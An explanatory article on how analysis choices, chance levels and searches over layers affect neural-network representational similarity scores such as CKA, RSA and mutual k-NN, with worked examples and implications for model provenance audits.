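# How arbitrary analysis choices change measures of similarity between neural network representations, and what this means for model audits

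## What is compared, and what the analyst has to choose

A neural network computes its output in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers that represents the input. Researchers compare these numbers across networks to find out whether two models organise the same inputs in similar ways. They condense the comparison into one score with a formula called a representational similarity measure. Some of these formulas come from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain recordings with computer models. In machine learning, people now use them to study how training changes a network, whether separately built models converge, how a multilingual model arranges its languages, and whether one company's model descends from another's. The score depends on both the two models and the analyst's decisions, most of which have no standard answer.

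### From an input to a vector

A network with L layers is a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, define the representation of an input at layer l as what comes out after the first l functions:

representation of x at layer l = f⁽ˡ⁾( … f⁽²⁾( f⁽¹⁾(x) ) … )

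A layer represents each input as a vector of d numbers, one for each unit (artificial neuron). Stacking the vectors for n inputs gives a representation matrix X with n rows and d columns. A second network, run on the same inputs in the same order, gives a matrix Y that also has n rows but may have a different number of columns.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute one vector per token at each layer. A sentence of twelve tokens yields twelve vectors per layer, which the analyst has to turn into a single row of X. At each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. In GPT-type models, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so the last vector depends on the whole text, while the first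 depends only on the first token. The analyst also has to reduce an image network's vectors, which correspond to positions in the picture, to a single row.

Comparing X with Y column by column fails because the order of the columns carries no meaning. Suppose a layer produces the vector h and the next layer multiplies it by a table of weights W. If the units are shuffled with a permutation matrix P and the weights are shuffled to match, then (WPᵀ)(Ph) = Wh. The network computes the same thing as before, though the unit in place 7 may now be in place 300. Nothing makes two training runs from different random starting weights settle on the same order, or even give any one concept its own unit, and two different architectures may have different numbers of units. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) conclude in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, a study of speech models, that without a shared coordinate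 system there is nothing to correlate.

Analysts can get around this in two ways. One is to compare relations between inputs. If "cat" lies closer to "dog" than to "truck" in both networks, their representations are similar in that respect, whatever their units stand for. The other is to search for a rotation or other linear map that aligns the two sets of vectors, and then score how well they fit.

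### The measures

Below, ‖u‖ is the length of a vector u, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors within one network:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. Cosine similarity between vectors from two different networks is meaningless unless the analyst has first aligned the two spaces.

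Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole matrices. After subtracting from each column its mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

A more intuitive way to calculate the same number is to treat each network's n × n table of inner products between inputs as one long vector and take the cosine between the two vectors. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) interprets CKA this way. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one network also have a large one in the other.

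Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works with distances:

RSA(X, Y) = ρ( D(X), D(Y) )

Here D(X) lists the n(n − 1)/2 distances between the first network's representations of every pair of inputs, D(Y) does the same for the second network, and ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the distances, so RSA is high when both networks rank the pairs alike, from most similar to least. RSA is a family of measures, because its definition doesn't specify which distance to use in D.

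Procrustes analysis looks for the best fit after a rotation or reflection Q:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

This is a distance, so 0 is a perfect fit and larger values are worse. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) turns it into a similarity by centring both matrices and computing 1 − d/‖Y‖, which can fall below zero for a poor fit. The formula for d as written requires X and Y to have the same width, but Klabunde and colleagues give an equivalent one that does not, d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY (the amounts by which that matrix stretches space along its principal directions). The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of these singular values, so a few dominant directions weigh more heavily in CKA than in Procrustes.

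Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows any linear recombination of the columns. It looks for weights w and v such that the combined columns Xw and Yv correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max over w, v of corr(Xw, Yv)

It then finds another pair of weightings, uncorrelated with those already found, and repeats this until there are as many pairs as the narrower matrix has dimensions. The usual score is the average of these correlations. A common variant, SVCCA, first drops the directions in which the vectors vary least, typically keeping enough directions to explain 99 per cent of the variance.

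Mutual k-NN looks only at neighbours. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in the first network, Nᵢ(X), and in the second, Nᵢ(Y), and average the share they have in common:

mutual k-NN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(X) ∩ Nᵢ(Y)| / k

If five of an input's ten neighbours are the same in both representations, the input contributes 0.5. Klabunde and colleagues describe a Jaccard version that divides by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, so the same input contributes 5/15, or 0.33. A figure for "neighbour overlap" is therefore hard to interpret unless the denominator is stated. Similar names can also refer to different things. Lu and colleagues define "mutual nearest neighbours" as pairs of points, one from each set, that are each among the other's nearest neighbours, and finding them requires distances across the two sets.

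A probe answers a different sort of question. It is a small model g, often a linear classifier, that the analyst trains to read some property zᵢ (the tense of a sentence, say) out of the representation xᵢ:

choose g to minimise (1/n) Σᵢ loss( g(xᵢ), zᵢ )

The score is g's accuracy on inputs held out of its training. The analyst trains one probe per network and compares their accuracies, rather than comparing X with Y directly. Khaous and Wisniewski point out that the result depends on how flexible g is, because a flexible enough family of functions can predict nearly anything from nearly anything.

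### The choices, in the order they arise

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether two language models organise animal names in the same way. This question leaves at least eight choices open.

The analyst needs a list of animals. Two hundred common mammals make a different test from two hundred species spread across the animal kingdom. The number of animals also matters, since some measures give higher scores by chance when there are few inputs and many dimensions. The analyst must also decide what counts as a row. "Dog", "hound" and "puppy" can be three rows or be averaged into one. Khaous and Wisniewski treat these as two separate decisions, which inputs to include and how to group them. Both are made before X exists, so no mathematical property of a measure can guard against their effects. The resulting rows form the condition set.

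The analyst also has to choose the context for each word. The model can receive "otter" alone, "otter" inside a fixed template, or two hundred natural sentences about otters. In the last two cases, attention will carry some information from the surrounding words into the vector.

A sentence has several tokens, and even "otter" may be split into more than one, so the analyst next has to choose how to pool the token vectors into a single vector. Common methods are to average the vectors of all the tokens, take only the last token's vector, or use only the tokens of the animal's name. An average can weight every token equally or give frequent words less weight. Scaling each token's vector to length 1 first also changes the result, because otherwise the longest vectors dominate the mean. When a row represents a category, the analyst then combines the vectors of its members, using the mean or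 the median.

The analyst has to choose which layers to compare. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, they can compare the final layers, layers at the same relative depth, or all 768 pairs.

Centring and scaling come next, and both can affect the comparison. Klabunde and colleagues explain that subtracting the mean from each column preserves the distances between inputs but changes the angles. Scaling each row to length 1 keeps the angles and changes the distances, and rescaling each column separately changes both. The column mean also depends on which inputs are in the list, so with centring, adding forty fish inputs changes the angle between two cat inputs. Linear CKA includes centring in its definition, but RSA with cosine distance and mutual k-NN with cosine similarity do not, so the analyst has to decide whether to centre.

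The analyst then chooses a measure and its settings. These are the distance and the correlation in RSA, the size of the neighbourhood in mutual k-NN, and the amount of variance to keep in SVCCA. Khaous and Wisniewski project both systems to the same number of dimensions before applying Procrustes, and the analyst has to choose that number too, since the definition does not specify it.

Last, an analyst who has compared many pairs of layers must choose how to report the scores. The full table gives the most information but is hard to quote. Many papers report the maximum, which Gröger and colleagues show tends to rise with the number of pairs searched, even when the models have nothing in common.

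The analyst has to make a choice at each of eight steps: inputs, context, pooling, layer, centring and scaling, measure, settings, and summary. With only two options at each step, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible analyses of the same two models, any of which could be used to answer the question about animals.

### Three vectors

One of these choices can reverse a result even in a very small example, such as deciding whether a = (5, 1) or b = (10, −0.5) is nearer to q = (10, 1).

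The cosine of q with a is 0.995 and with b is 0.989, so a is the nearest neighbour. Centring the data subtracts the mean of the three vectors, (8.33, 0.5), which gives q = (1.67, 0.5), a = (−3.33, 0.5) and b = (1.67, −1). The cosine of q with a is then −0.90 and with b is 0.67, so b is now the nearest neighbour.

All three vectors have a large positive first coordinate. Before centring, this shared direction pushes every cosine close to 1, and the small tilt from the second coordinate separates a from b. After centring, only departures from the average remain. The first coordinate of a is far below the average, while those of q and b are above it.

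By straight-line distance, b is closer to q than a is (1.5 against 5). Centring doesn't change this, because subtracting the same vector from every point leaves the distances between points unchanged. If the analyst also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, a and b tie exactly: both have a cosine of −0.32 with q.

| Procedure | q with a | q with b | Nearest to q |
|---|---|---|---|
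| Cosine, raw vectors | 0.995 | 0.989 | a |
| Cosine, centred | −0.90 | 0.67 | b |
| Cosine, centred and scaled | −0.32 | −0.32 | tie |
| Straight-line distance, raw or centred | 5 | 1.5 | b |

Which of these is correct depends on whether the shared direction matters to the question. If the first coordinate reflects something common to every input, such as the language of the text, and the analyst wants to know how the inputs differ, the analyst should remove it. If the analyst cares about the network's overall response, of which that direction is the largest part, removing it discards what they want to measure. Real language models often have a dominant shared direction, a property called anisotropy, so the numbers are less contrived than they look.

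Something very similar happened in a published comparison of networks with the brain. Several groups had reported that a network with random weights resembles the primary visual cortex (V1) at least as closely as a trained one does. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, re-examined one such result from the same author's earlier work. The data were brain scans of three people looking at 720 images, and the measure was RSA. With the networks' features left raw, the untrained network scored higher by 0.030 (95 per cent interval 0.018 to 0.042). With each feature standardised over the images, the trained network scored higher by 0.011 (0.005 to 0.017). Under the original procedure the scores ranged only from 0.008 to 0.053, so a difference of 0.03 is large by comparison.

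Leutenegger then crossed four ways of normalising the features with three distances and three ways of normalising the brain responses. Of the 36 combinations, 28 are distinct, because centring doesn't change straight-line distance. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 of the 28 and the trained one in 9, while in the other 14 the interval included zero. The untrained network's advantage in the original analysis came largely from a pattern of brain response common to all the images. The original analysis left that pattern in and also left the network's features uncentred. The first row of the table above shows the same effect on a smaller scale. A second dataset, with eight people, supports this explanation. With that dataset's standard normalisation, the untrained network led in none of the 28 analyses, but it did lead under the original choice of features and distance when Leutenegger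 left the common pattern in. Leutenegger cautions that the results apply only to the three people in the first dataset and the eight in the second, not to observers in general, but the arithmetic of RSA is the same when both matrices come from language models.

### Choices that move every score, and choices that change the order

Not every choice changes the ranking. Khaous and Wisniewski distinguish a choice's common effect from its differential effect. Let δₘ be the change in model m's score when the analyst switches from one option to another. The common effect is the average of δₘ over the models, and the differential effect is its variance. If every model gains 0.05, the common effect is 0.05, the differential effect is zero, and the ranking stays the same. If the models gain different amounts, the gaps between them change, and two models swap places when the lower-scoring model's gain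 exceeds the other's by more than the original gap. The same distinction applies to concepts within one model. In the three-vector example, centring lowers a's cosine by 1.90 and b's by only 0.32.

Their data include both sorts. They scored 27 representations of speech, ranging from trained networks to untrained ones, on how well each recovers the known acoustic arrangement of vowels. Summarising each vowel by the median of its examples instead of the mean slightly lowered the typical score of every family of representations, and changed the 0.047 gap between pre-trained models and simple spectral features by about 0.004. Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised scores by 0.077 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest 0.03. The lead of a strong trained model over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. The trained model still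 scored higher, but the same change might have reversed the order of a closer pair.

The analyst can sometimes use algebra to tell which kind a choice is. Squaring a Procrustes distance changes the values but not their order, and multiplying a whole matrix by ten does not change a cosine. For most of the choices in the animal example, no such argument exists, so the analyst has to run the analysis both ways to learn the differential effect. The result holds only for the models compared, because a choice that affects two large models similarly may affect a large and a small one very differently.

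### Why this matters more in an audit

Auditors examine models that other people will rely on. They use similarity scores as evidence of a model's provenance (whether its developer built it by fine-tuning somebody else's model) and of what it encodes, including how well it represents different languages. Khaous and Wisniewski found that changing analysis choices that papers rarely report altered rankings of languages much more than rankings of models. They warn that claims about a multilingual model representing some languages as well as others are more fragile than they look in print.

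An undeclared analysis choice does less harm in exploratory work than in an audit. The researcher still has the models and the inputs, and a misleading score usually leads to no more than one extra experiment. The recipient of an audit, perhaps a court or a customer, sees a number and often cannot recompute it. The parties may also have a financial stake in the result, and with 256 defensible analyses available, at least one probably favours the side paying for the audit. An auditor can select a favourable analysis without meaning to cheat, by trying three settings and keeping the one that "worked".

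Analysis choices that shift every similarity score equally can also change the result of an audit that uses a fixed threshold, even though they don't change how pairs of models rank. Suppose a score above 0.9 indicates copying. A pooling method that adds 0.05 to every pair's score would move every pair between 0.85 and 0.9 above the threshold.

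## What the formulas imply about invariance, chance similarity and choice of layer

A similarity measure's formula shows, before anyone runs a model, which differences between two networks the measure cannot detect, what score it gives to networks with nothing in common, and how much searching over layers adds to the score. Most published argument has been about the differences that a measure ignores, and Khaous and Wisniewski know of no methodological debate about these measures that concerns anything else. They attribute this to the lack of an outside standard for the correct similarity of two networks, which forces researchers to judge a measure by controls within the comparison.

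### What each measure ignores

Some invariance is necessary, since the order of a network's units carries no meaning. But each further invariance hides a difference that might matter.

CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear map, meaning any stretching, shearing or rotation that another linear map can undo. If XA replaces X, the weights A⁻¹w give the same combined column as w did, because XAA⁻¹w = Xw, so every correlation stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed linear CKA for comparing networks in 2019, considered this too permissive. As Khaous and Wisniewski summarise the objection, CCA treats directions in which the vectors vary a lot the same as directions in which they barely vary, and this makes trained and untrained networks look similar. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial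 Neural Networks*, recount that in the 2019 tests several common measures failed to match corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, while CKA matched them.

The objection becomes decisive when a layer has at least as many units (d) as the analyst has inputs (n). The n input vectors can then be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If they are, an invertible linear map can turn them into any other n such vectors of the same width. A measure that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps must then give the same score whether X comes from a trained network, an untrained one or a random number generator. This usually applies to a language model with 4,096 units per layer tested on 200 sentences. SVCCA avoids the problem only because it drops the low-variance directions first.

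The other measures are invariant to fewer changes, or to different ones. The table assumes that Procrustes uses centred matrices, RSA uses straight-line distance and Spearman's correlation, and mutual k-NN uses straight-line distance. "Yes" means that the change can alter the score.

| Change to one network's vectors | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Mutual k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect them | no | no | no | no | no |
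| Add the same vector to all of them | no | no | no | no | no |
| Multiply all of them by ten | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Stretch or duplicate one unit | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Alter all distances but keep their order | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The entries in the RSA column depend on which distance is used. Correlation distance first subtracts each vector's average over the units. Rotating the data changes that average, so RSA with correlation distance can change too. Murphy and colleagues describe this sensitivity to rotation as the main practical difference between RSA and CKA.

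Duplicating a unit need not change anything a network does. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, compare a network that has one copy each of two features with a network that has M copies of the first feature and divides its outgoing weight among them. Both compute the same function, yet their RSA score, calculated here from tables of inner products, falls towards a limit below 1 as M grows. The arithmetic for CKA is short. If the two features are centred, at right angles and of length 1, then

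CKA = (M + 1) / √(2(M² + 1))

This is 1 for M = 1, 0.77 for M = 10 and close to 0.71 for very large M. Multiplying the feature by √M has the same effect as making M copies. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, so anyone who has the network's weights can scale a unit up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor without changing the network's output. Murphy and colleagues also cite Davari and colleagues, who changed CKA to arbitrary values while a network kept behaving as before.

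Duplicating features can change neighbour scores because it can change which points are nearest. For example, if q is (0, 0), a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1.5), the nearest neighbour of q is a, at a squared distance of 1, compared with 2.25 for b. With four copies of the first feature, the squared distance to a is 4 and b becomes the nearest neighbour.

Neighbour scores do ignore changes that preserve the order of all distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that training alone can produce such changes. They study an idealised form of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place matching items close together and other items apart. Two networks trained with different contrastive objectives end up with different distances in the same order. If a squared distance is D in the first network, it is 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the second, where t is a setting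 of the objective called the temperature.

In an example with t = 0.1 and four texts that form two pairs, the cosine in the first network is 0.9 within a pair and 0 between pairs. In the second network it is 0.37 within a pair and still practically 0 between pairs. Every text keeps its partner as its nearest neighbour, so mutual k-NN with k = 1 gives a perfect score. RSA also gives a perfect score, but CKA gives 0.88. The networks pair up the texts in the same way but differ in how strongly they group them, so whether an analyst should count them as alike depends on which of these the analyst wants to know about. Shi and colleagues also report that trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of their predictions, so the theorem shows that the pattern can occur but not how often.

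Two representations are guaranteed to give every input the same neighbours only if their CKA is exactly 1, which means that their distances are the same up to scale. A CKA of 0.96 guarantees very little about neighbours. Shi and colleagues show that independent noise in the distances multiplies CKA by about 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the size of the noise relative to the overall spread of the distances. Noise at 30 per cent of the spread therefore lowers CKA only from 1 to about 0.96, but it can reorder neighbours whose distances differ by much less than the noise. CKA can also change while every input keeps its neighbours, for example if an analyst moves whole clusters of inputs around but keeps them well apart.

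### The score of two unrelated networks

A linear CKA similarity of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, may be lower than would be expected by chance, even though a reader will probably take it as strong evidence of a relationship.

Suppose X and Y are n × d matrices of independent standard Gaussian numbers whose columns have then been centred. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of products of unrelated numbers, and its square has an expected value of n − 1. There are d² entries, so the numerator of CKA has an expected value of (n − 1)d².

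For the denominator, XᵀX has d diagonal entries. These are sums of squares, and their own squares average (n − 1)(n + 1). It also has d(d − 1) other entries, whose squares average n − 1. The total is

d(n − 1)(n + 1) + d(d − 1)(n − 1) = d(n − 1)(n + d)

YᵀY has the same total, so the denominator ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ is about d(n − 1)(n + d). Dividing gives

CKA of unrelated matrices ≈ (n − 1)d² / ( d(n − 1)(n + d) ) = d / (n + d)

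Murphy and colleagues quote an older approximation that also covers unequal widths and gives d/(d + n + 1) when the widths are equal. For n = 200 inputs and d = 8,192 dimensions, both formulas give 0.976. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same value for two unrelated, randomly generated Gaussian matrices of this size.

This happens because random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other in a space with far more dimensions than there are inputs. Each network's table of inner products then has large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and small numbers elsewhere. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is close to 1 when both are almost entirely diagonal.

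CKA also tends to 1 when networks do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues show this for pairs of Gaussian representations with a shared part, however small, as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed. Repeating the calculation above for their construction gives about (nc + d)/(n + d), where c is the CKA with unlimited inputs. With 200 inputs, 8,192 dimensions and a moderate true value of 0.25, the expected score is 0.982, which is only 0.006 higher than for unrelated representations.

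Real representations rarely spread evenly over all their dimensions, and this lowers the chance level. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all ways of pairing the rows of X with the rows of Y:

average CKA under random pairing = √(p_X p_Y) / (n − 1)

Here p is the effective dimension (or participation ratio) of a representation. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along its principal directions, p = (Σλ)²/Σλ². It equals 1 when one direction carries all the variance and is highest when all directions have equal variance. Two layers with 4,096 units each but an effective dimension of 20 have a chance level of only 20/199, or 0.10, on 200 inputs. Strong anisotropy therefore makes raw CKA less inflated than the width suggests. Layers of the same width in the same model can also have very different chance levels, because their effective dimensions can differ.

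This formula explains why noise can either lower or raise CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that strong, irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations lowers their CKA. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), added noise raised CKA. Strong noise increases the noisy representation's effective dimension to about n − 1, which moves the chance level to √(p/(n − 1)), where p is the clean representation's effective dimension. CKA moves towards this level, so it falls when p is small but can rise when p is large enough for the chance level to exceed the original score.

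Whether d/(n + d) is too high depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, consider a scientist who records a random sample of neurons from each of two populations and wants to know how similar the populations are. Suppose every input is equally unlike every other in both populations. The populations then have identical tables of inner products and a true CKA of 1, but the CKA calculated from n inputs and d Gaussian neurons from each is about d/(n + d). With the sizes used by Tang and colleagues, this is again 0.976, which is slightly below the true value. Auditors of an artificial network can usually record every unit in a layer and want to compare those units, so the relevant error for them is the inflation.

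### Debiased CKA, and chance levels for the other measures

Since the inflation comes from the diagonal, the correction removes it. Write K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ for the two tables of inner products, and K̃ and L̃ for the same tables with zeros on the diagonal. The corrected measure of how far the tables agree is

H(K, L) = [ S₁ + S₂ / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S₃ / (n − 2) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

The three sums are:

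- S₁, the sum over all pairs of inputs of the entry in K̃ times the matching entry in L̃;
- S₂, the total of all entries in K̃ times the total of all entries in L̃;
- S₃, the sum over inputs of the input's row total in K̃ times its row total in L̃.

S₂ and S₃ do the work of centring without bringing the diagonal back. Debiased CKA is then

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √( H(K, K) H(L, L) )

H comes from work by Song and colleagues on testing statistical dependence, and Kornblith and colleagues used it in CKA in an updated version of their paper. H needs at least four inputs. Debiased CKA, unlike ordinary CKA, can be negative.

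In Tang and colleagues' experiment, debiasing lowered the score of the unrelated matrices from 0.976 to 0.001. Shi and colleagues show that under random pairing the debiased score averages exactly zero, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))). For 200 inputs the standard deviation is 0.007, so a score of 0.001 is indistinguishable from zero.

Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on a wider range of sizes by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns (the formula for unequal widths predicts a rise from about 0.07 to 0.71), while debiased CKA stayed at zero. They then compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of brain activity in people looking at the same pictures. For magnetoencephalography recordings, ordinary CKA was as high after shuffling as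 before, and debiased CKA was zero both times. For brain scans, debiased CKA showed a small positive similarity that disappeared with shuffling. An analyst using ordinary CKA without the shuffled control would have reported a sizeable similarity to both kinds of recording.

Debiased CKA is not completely unbiased. H is unbiased for a fixed set of units, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong and colleagues prove that when the units are a random sample, no estimator of CKA or of the squared Procrustes distance can be unbiased. They construct cases in which the true CKA is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1) for a probability p, and show that the average of any estimator must be a polynomial in p, which this expression is not. Their alternative, the centred kernel distance, uses subtraction instead of division and has an unbiased estimator, but it depends on the overall scale of each network's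 activations.

Mutual k-NN has a much lower chance level, which doesn't depend on the network's width. If the pairing is random, each of an input's k neighbours in X has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k neighbours in Y. The average share of neighbours in common is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Shi and colleagues show that this holds for any two representations without ties in distance, however clustered they are. The analyst sets both k and n, so the chance level can be the same for every pair of models. But it can also be high, such as 0.20 for ten neighbours among 50 inputs.

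| Inputs n | Width d | CKA | Debiased CKA, mean ± standard deviation | Mutual k-NN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 768 | 0.79 | 0 ± 0.007 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 8,192 | 0.98 | 0 ± 0.007 | 0.050 |
| 1,024 | 768 | 0.43 | 0 ± 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 0.89 | 0 ± 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 8,192 | 0.45 | 0 ± 0.0001 | 0.001 |

These are expected scores for unrelated Gaussian matrices. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA also stayed near zero at every width. RSA leaves out each input's distance to itself, and its correlation subtracts the average, which is roughly what debiasing does for CKA. Procrustes similarity rises with width because a rotation can map one set of nearly perpendicular vectors of equal length almost exactly onto another. Average CCA peaks where the width equals the number of inputs and then falls. Beyond that point, the columns of each matrix can reproduce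 any centred pattern over the inputs, so n − 1 of the correlations equal 1, and averaging them over d dimensions gives (n − 1)/d. Two very wide layers can therefore have a low average CCA simply because they are wide.

### Why a search over layers raises the score

If an analyst compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and reports the best match, that score is the maximum of M = L₁ × L₂ scores, where L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of layers. The maximum of many chance scores tends to be higher than a typical one, and this effect grows with depth because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare.

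Gröger and colleagues derive how fast this grows. Suppose that for unrelated models every layer pair has the same average score μ, and that the probability of exceeding it by t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ measures the scatter. The probability that at least one of M scores exceeds μ by t is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, M exp(−t²/2σ²). This sum stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until t reaches σ√(2 log M). Working out the average from there gives

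average of the maximum ≤ μ + 3σ√(log M)

The argument does not require the layer pairs to be independent, which matters because neighbouring layers in a network are usually very alike.

The upper bound on chance similarity grows slowly with the number of layer pairs M, because it is proportional to √(2 log M). Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, for which √(2 log M) is 3.2. Two 80-layer models have 6,400, for which it is 4.2, so the larger search adds about one standard deviation. For debiased CKA on 200 inputs, σ is 0.007 and the increase is negligible. On 30 inputs, σ is 0.05 and the best of 6,400 unrelated pairs could reach about 0.2. The actual values are lower than these upper bounds because neighbouring layers are similar to each other.

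The bound is more useful for showing how the maximum grows with the number of pairs than for estimating its size. Without data, the only guaranteed value of σ for a score between 0 and 1 is 0.5, which puts the bound above 1 for any realistic number of layers. The assumption of a common average is also wrong for ordinary CKA, whose chance level varies from layer to layer with the effective dimension. The maximum therefore tends to come from layers with a high chance level, in addition to rising with the number of pairs.

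### Calibration against shuffled pairings

Instead of deriving a chance level for every measure and every kind of search, Gröger and colleagues estimate it from the representations under study. Their procedure works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the statistic that the report will give. If this is the maximum over all layer pairs, compute every pair and take the maximum.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model's matrices, so that each input's vector in one model sits opposite some other input's vector in the other. Use the same shuffle for every layer. Recompute the whole statistic, including the maximum, and repeat this K times with new shuffles.
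3. Put the observed value and the K shuffled values in order and take the one at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Rescale the observed value T to (T − τ)/(1 − τ), and report zero if the result is negative. For a measure whose highest value is not 1, that value replaces the 1.

The same runs give a p-value of (1 + b) / (K + 1), where b is the number of shuffled values at least as high as the observed value.

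Applying the same shuffle to every layer preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the shuffled maxima reflect the search that the analyst made. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum does not account for that search. In a test with artificial models made of 2 to 128 layers of random numbers, Gröger and colleagues found that maxima of separately corrected scores still rose with depth, while scores corrected with the full procedure stayed level.

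The rescaling step can undo the compression that width causes. In the Gaussian example above, unrelated matrices score 0.976 and matrices with a true similarity of 0.25 score 0.982. Subtracting 0.976 from 0.982 and dividing by 1 − 0.976 recovers the 0.25. The calibrated score is slightly lower because τ is a high quantile of the shuffled scores rather than their average. A weak but real similarity can therefore become zero, so a calibrated zero means that the analyst could not distinguish the score from chance.

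The synthetic tests covered 128 to 4,096 inputs, 128 to 2,048 dimensions, and both Gaussian and heavier-tailed random numbers. For unrelated matrices, raw scores varied with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, and calibrated scores stayed at zero. The false positive rate was at or below the intended 5 per cent, and detection improved quickly as the researchers strengthened a shared signal. Raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6 when there was too much noise to detect any signal. Calibrated CKA agreed closely with debiased CKA, which is reassuring because the two correct the scores in different ways. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles take about 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card, because shuffling only reorders a table that the analyst already has.

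All these tests used inputs drawn independently of one another, so they could not reveal a failure of the procedure's main assumption, exchangeability. This is the assumption that if the two models are unrelated, every pairing of the rows is as likely as the one observed. Grouped inputs violate exchangeability. Suppose the inputs are 100 English and 100 Japanese sentences, and two models separate the languages but agree on nothing else. Shuffling all the rows together mixes the languages and removes the one similarity between the models, so the observed score easily exceeds the threshold. Shuffling only within each language keeps the division in the shuffled data, and the excess disappears. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles for grouped data, but the analyst has to know the groups to use them.

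Shi and colleagues raise a different objection about the maximum. The threshold for a maximum of CKA scores lies near the highest chance level of any layer pair, and that pair may not be the best match. Suppose two small models have a best score of 0.50 and a highest chance level of 0.20, while two larger models have 0.60 and 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.38 for the small models and 0.27 for the larger ones, which reverses their order. If the chance level at the larger models' best-matching layers were only 0.25, the calibrated score for those layers alone would be 0.47. Shi and colleagues observed such a reversal of a size trend in one family of language models. The problem doesn't arise in this form for mutual k-NN or debiased CKA, because every layer pair has the same chance level. For ordinary CKA, it is a good reason to publish the scores and chance levels of individual layer pairs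 alongside the calibrated maximum.

Shuffling the pairing cannot correct another error, which may be the most serious one in an audit. Shuffled scores show how similar two models would look if their responses to the same input were unrelated. But two language models that read the same text almost always respond in related ways, because both respond to its language, topic, vocabulary and perhaps length. The resulting similarity between their representations is real, but it is not evidence of where either model came from. Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights in seven language models with random numbers and ran the models on 200 questions. The average debiased CKA between them was 0.46, even though the randomized models had learned nothing and none was derived from another.

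When Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA stayed at zero. A plausible reason for the difference is that real questions have a structure that even an untrained network partly preserves, while Gaussian noise has none. If so, an auditor needs to use the score of unrelated models on the same inputs as the zero point, and shuffling cannot provide that score. Testing for statistical significance does not help either, because all 204 pairs of models in Gröger and colleagues' image and language comparisons were significantly similar.

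Xiong and colleagues make a related criticism in neuroscience, that setting the zero point by shuffling does not correct for the bias from recording only a sample of neurons. This bias matters less for artificial networks, because all their units are available, but sampling inputs remains a problem for both kinds of network.

### What theory can show without data

An auditor can calculate chance levels of similarity before collecting any activations. For a layer of 4,096 units that vary equally and independently, an auditor needs at least 19 times as many inputs as units, or about 78,000, to bring the chance level of ordinary CKA below 0.05. Few audits use that many inputs, so the case for debiased CKA holds whichever models are compared. Similarly, an analyst who wants a chance level of 0.01 with 200 inputs can only use a neighbourhood size k of 1 or 2.

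Theory can also show that an inference is invalid with a single counterexample. In the duplicated-feature example, two networks compute the same function but have a CKA well below 1, so a low score alone does not show that two models work differently.

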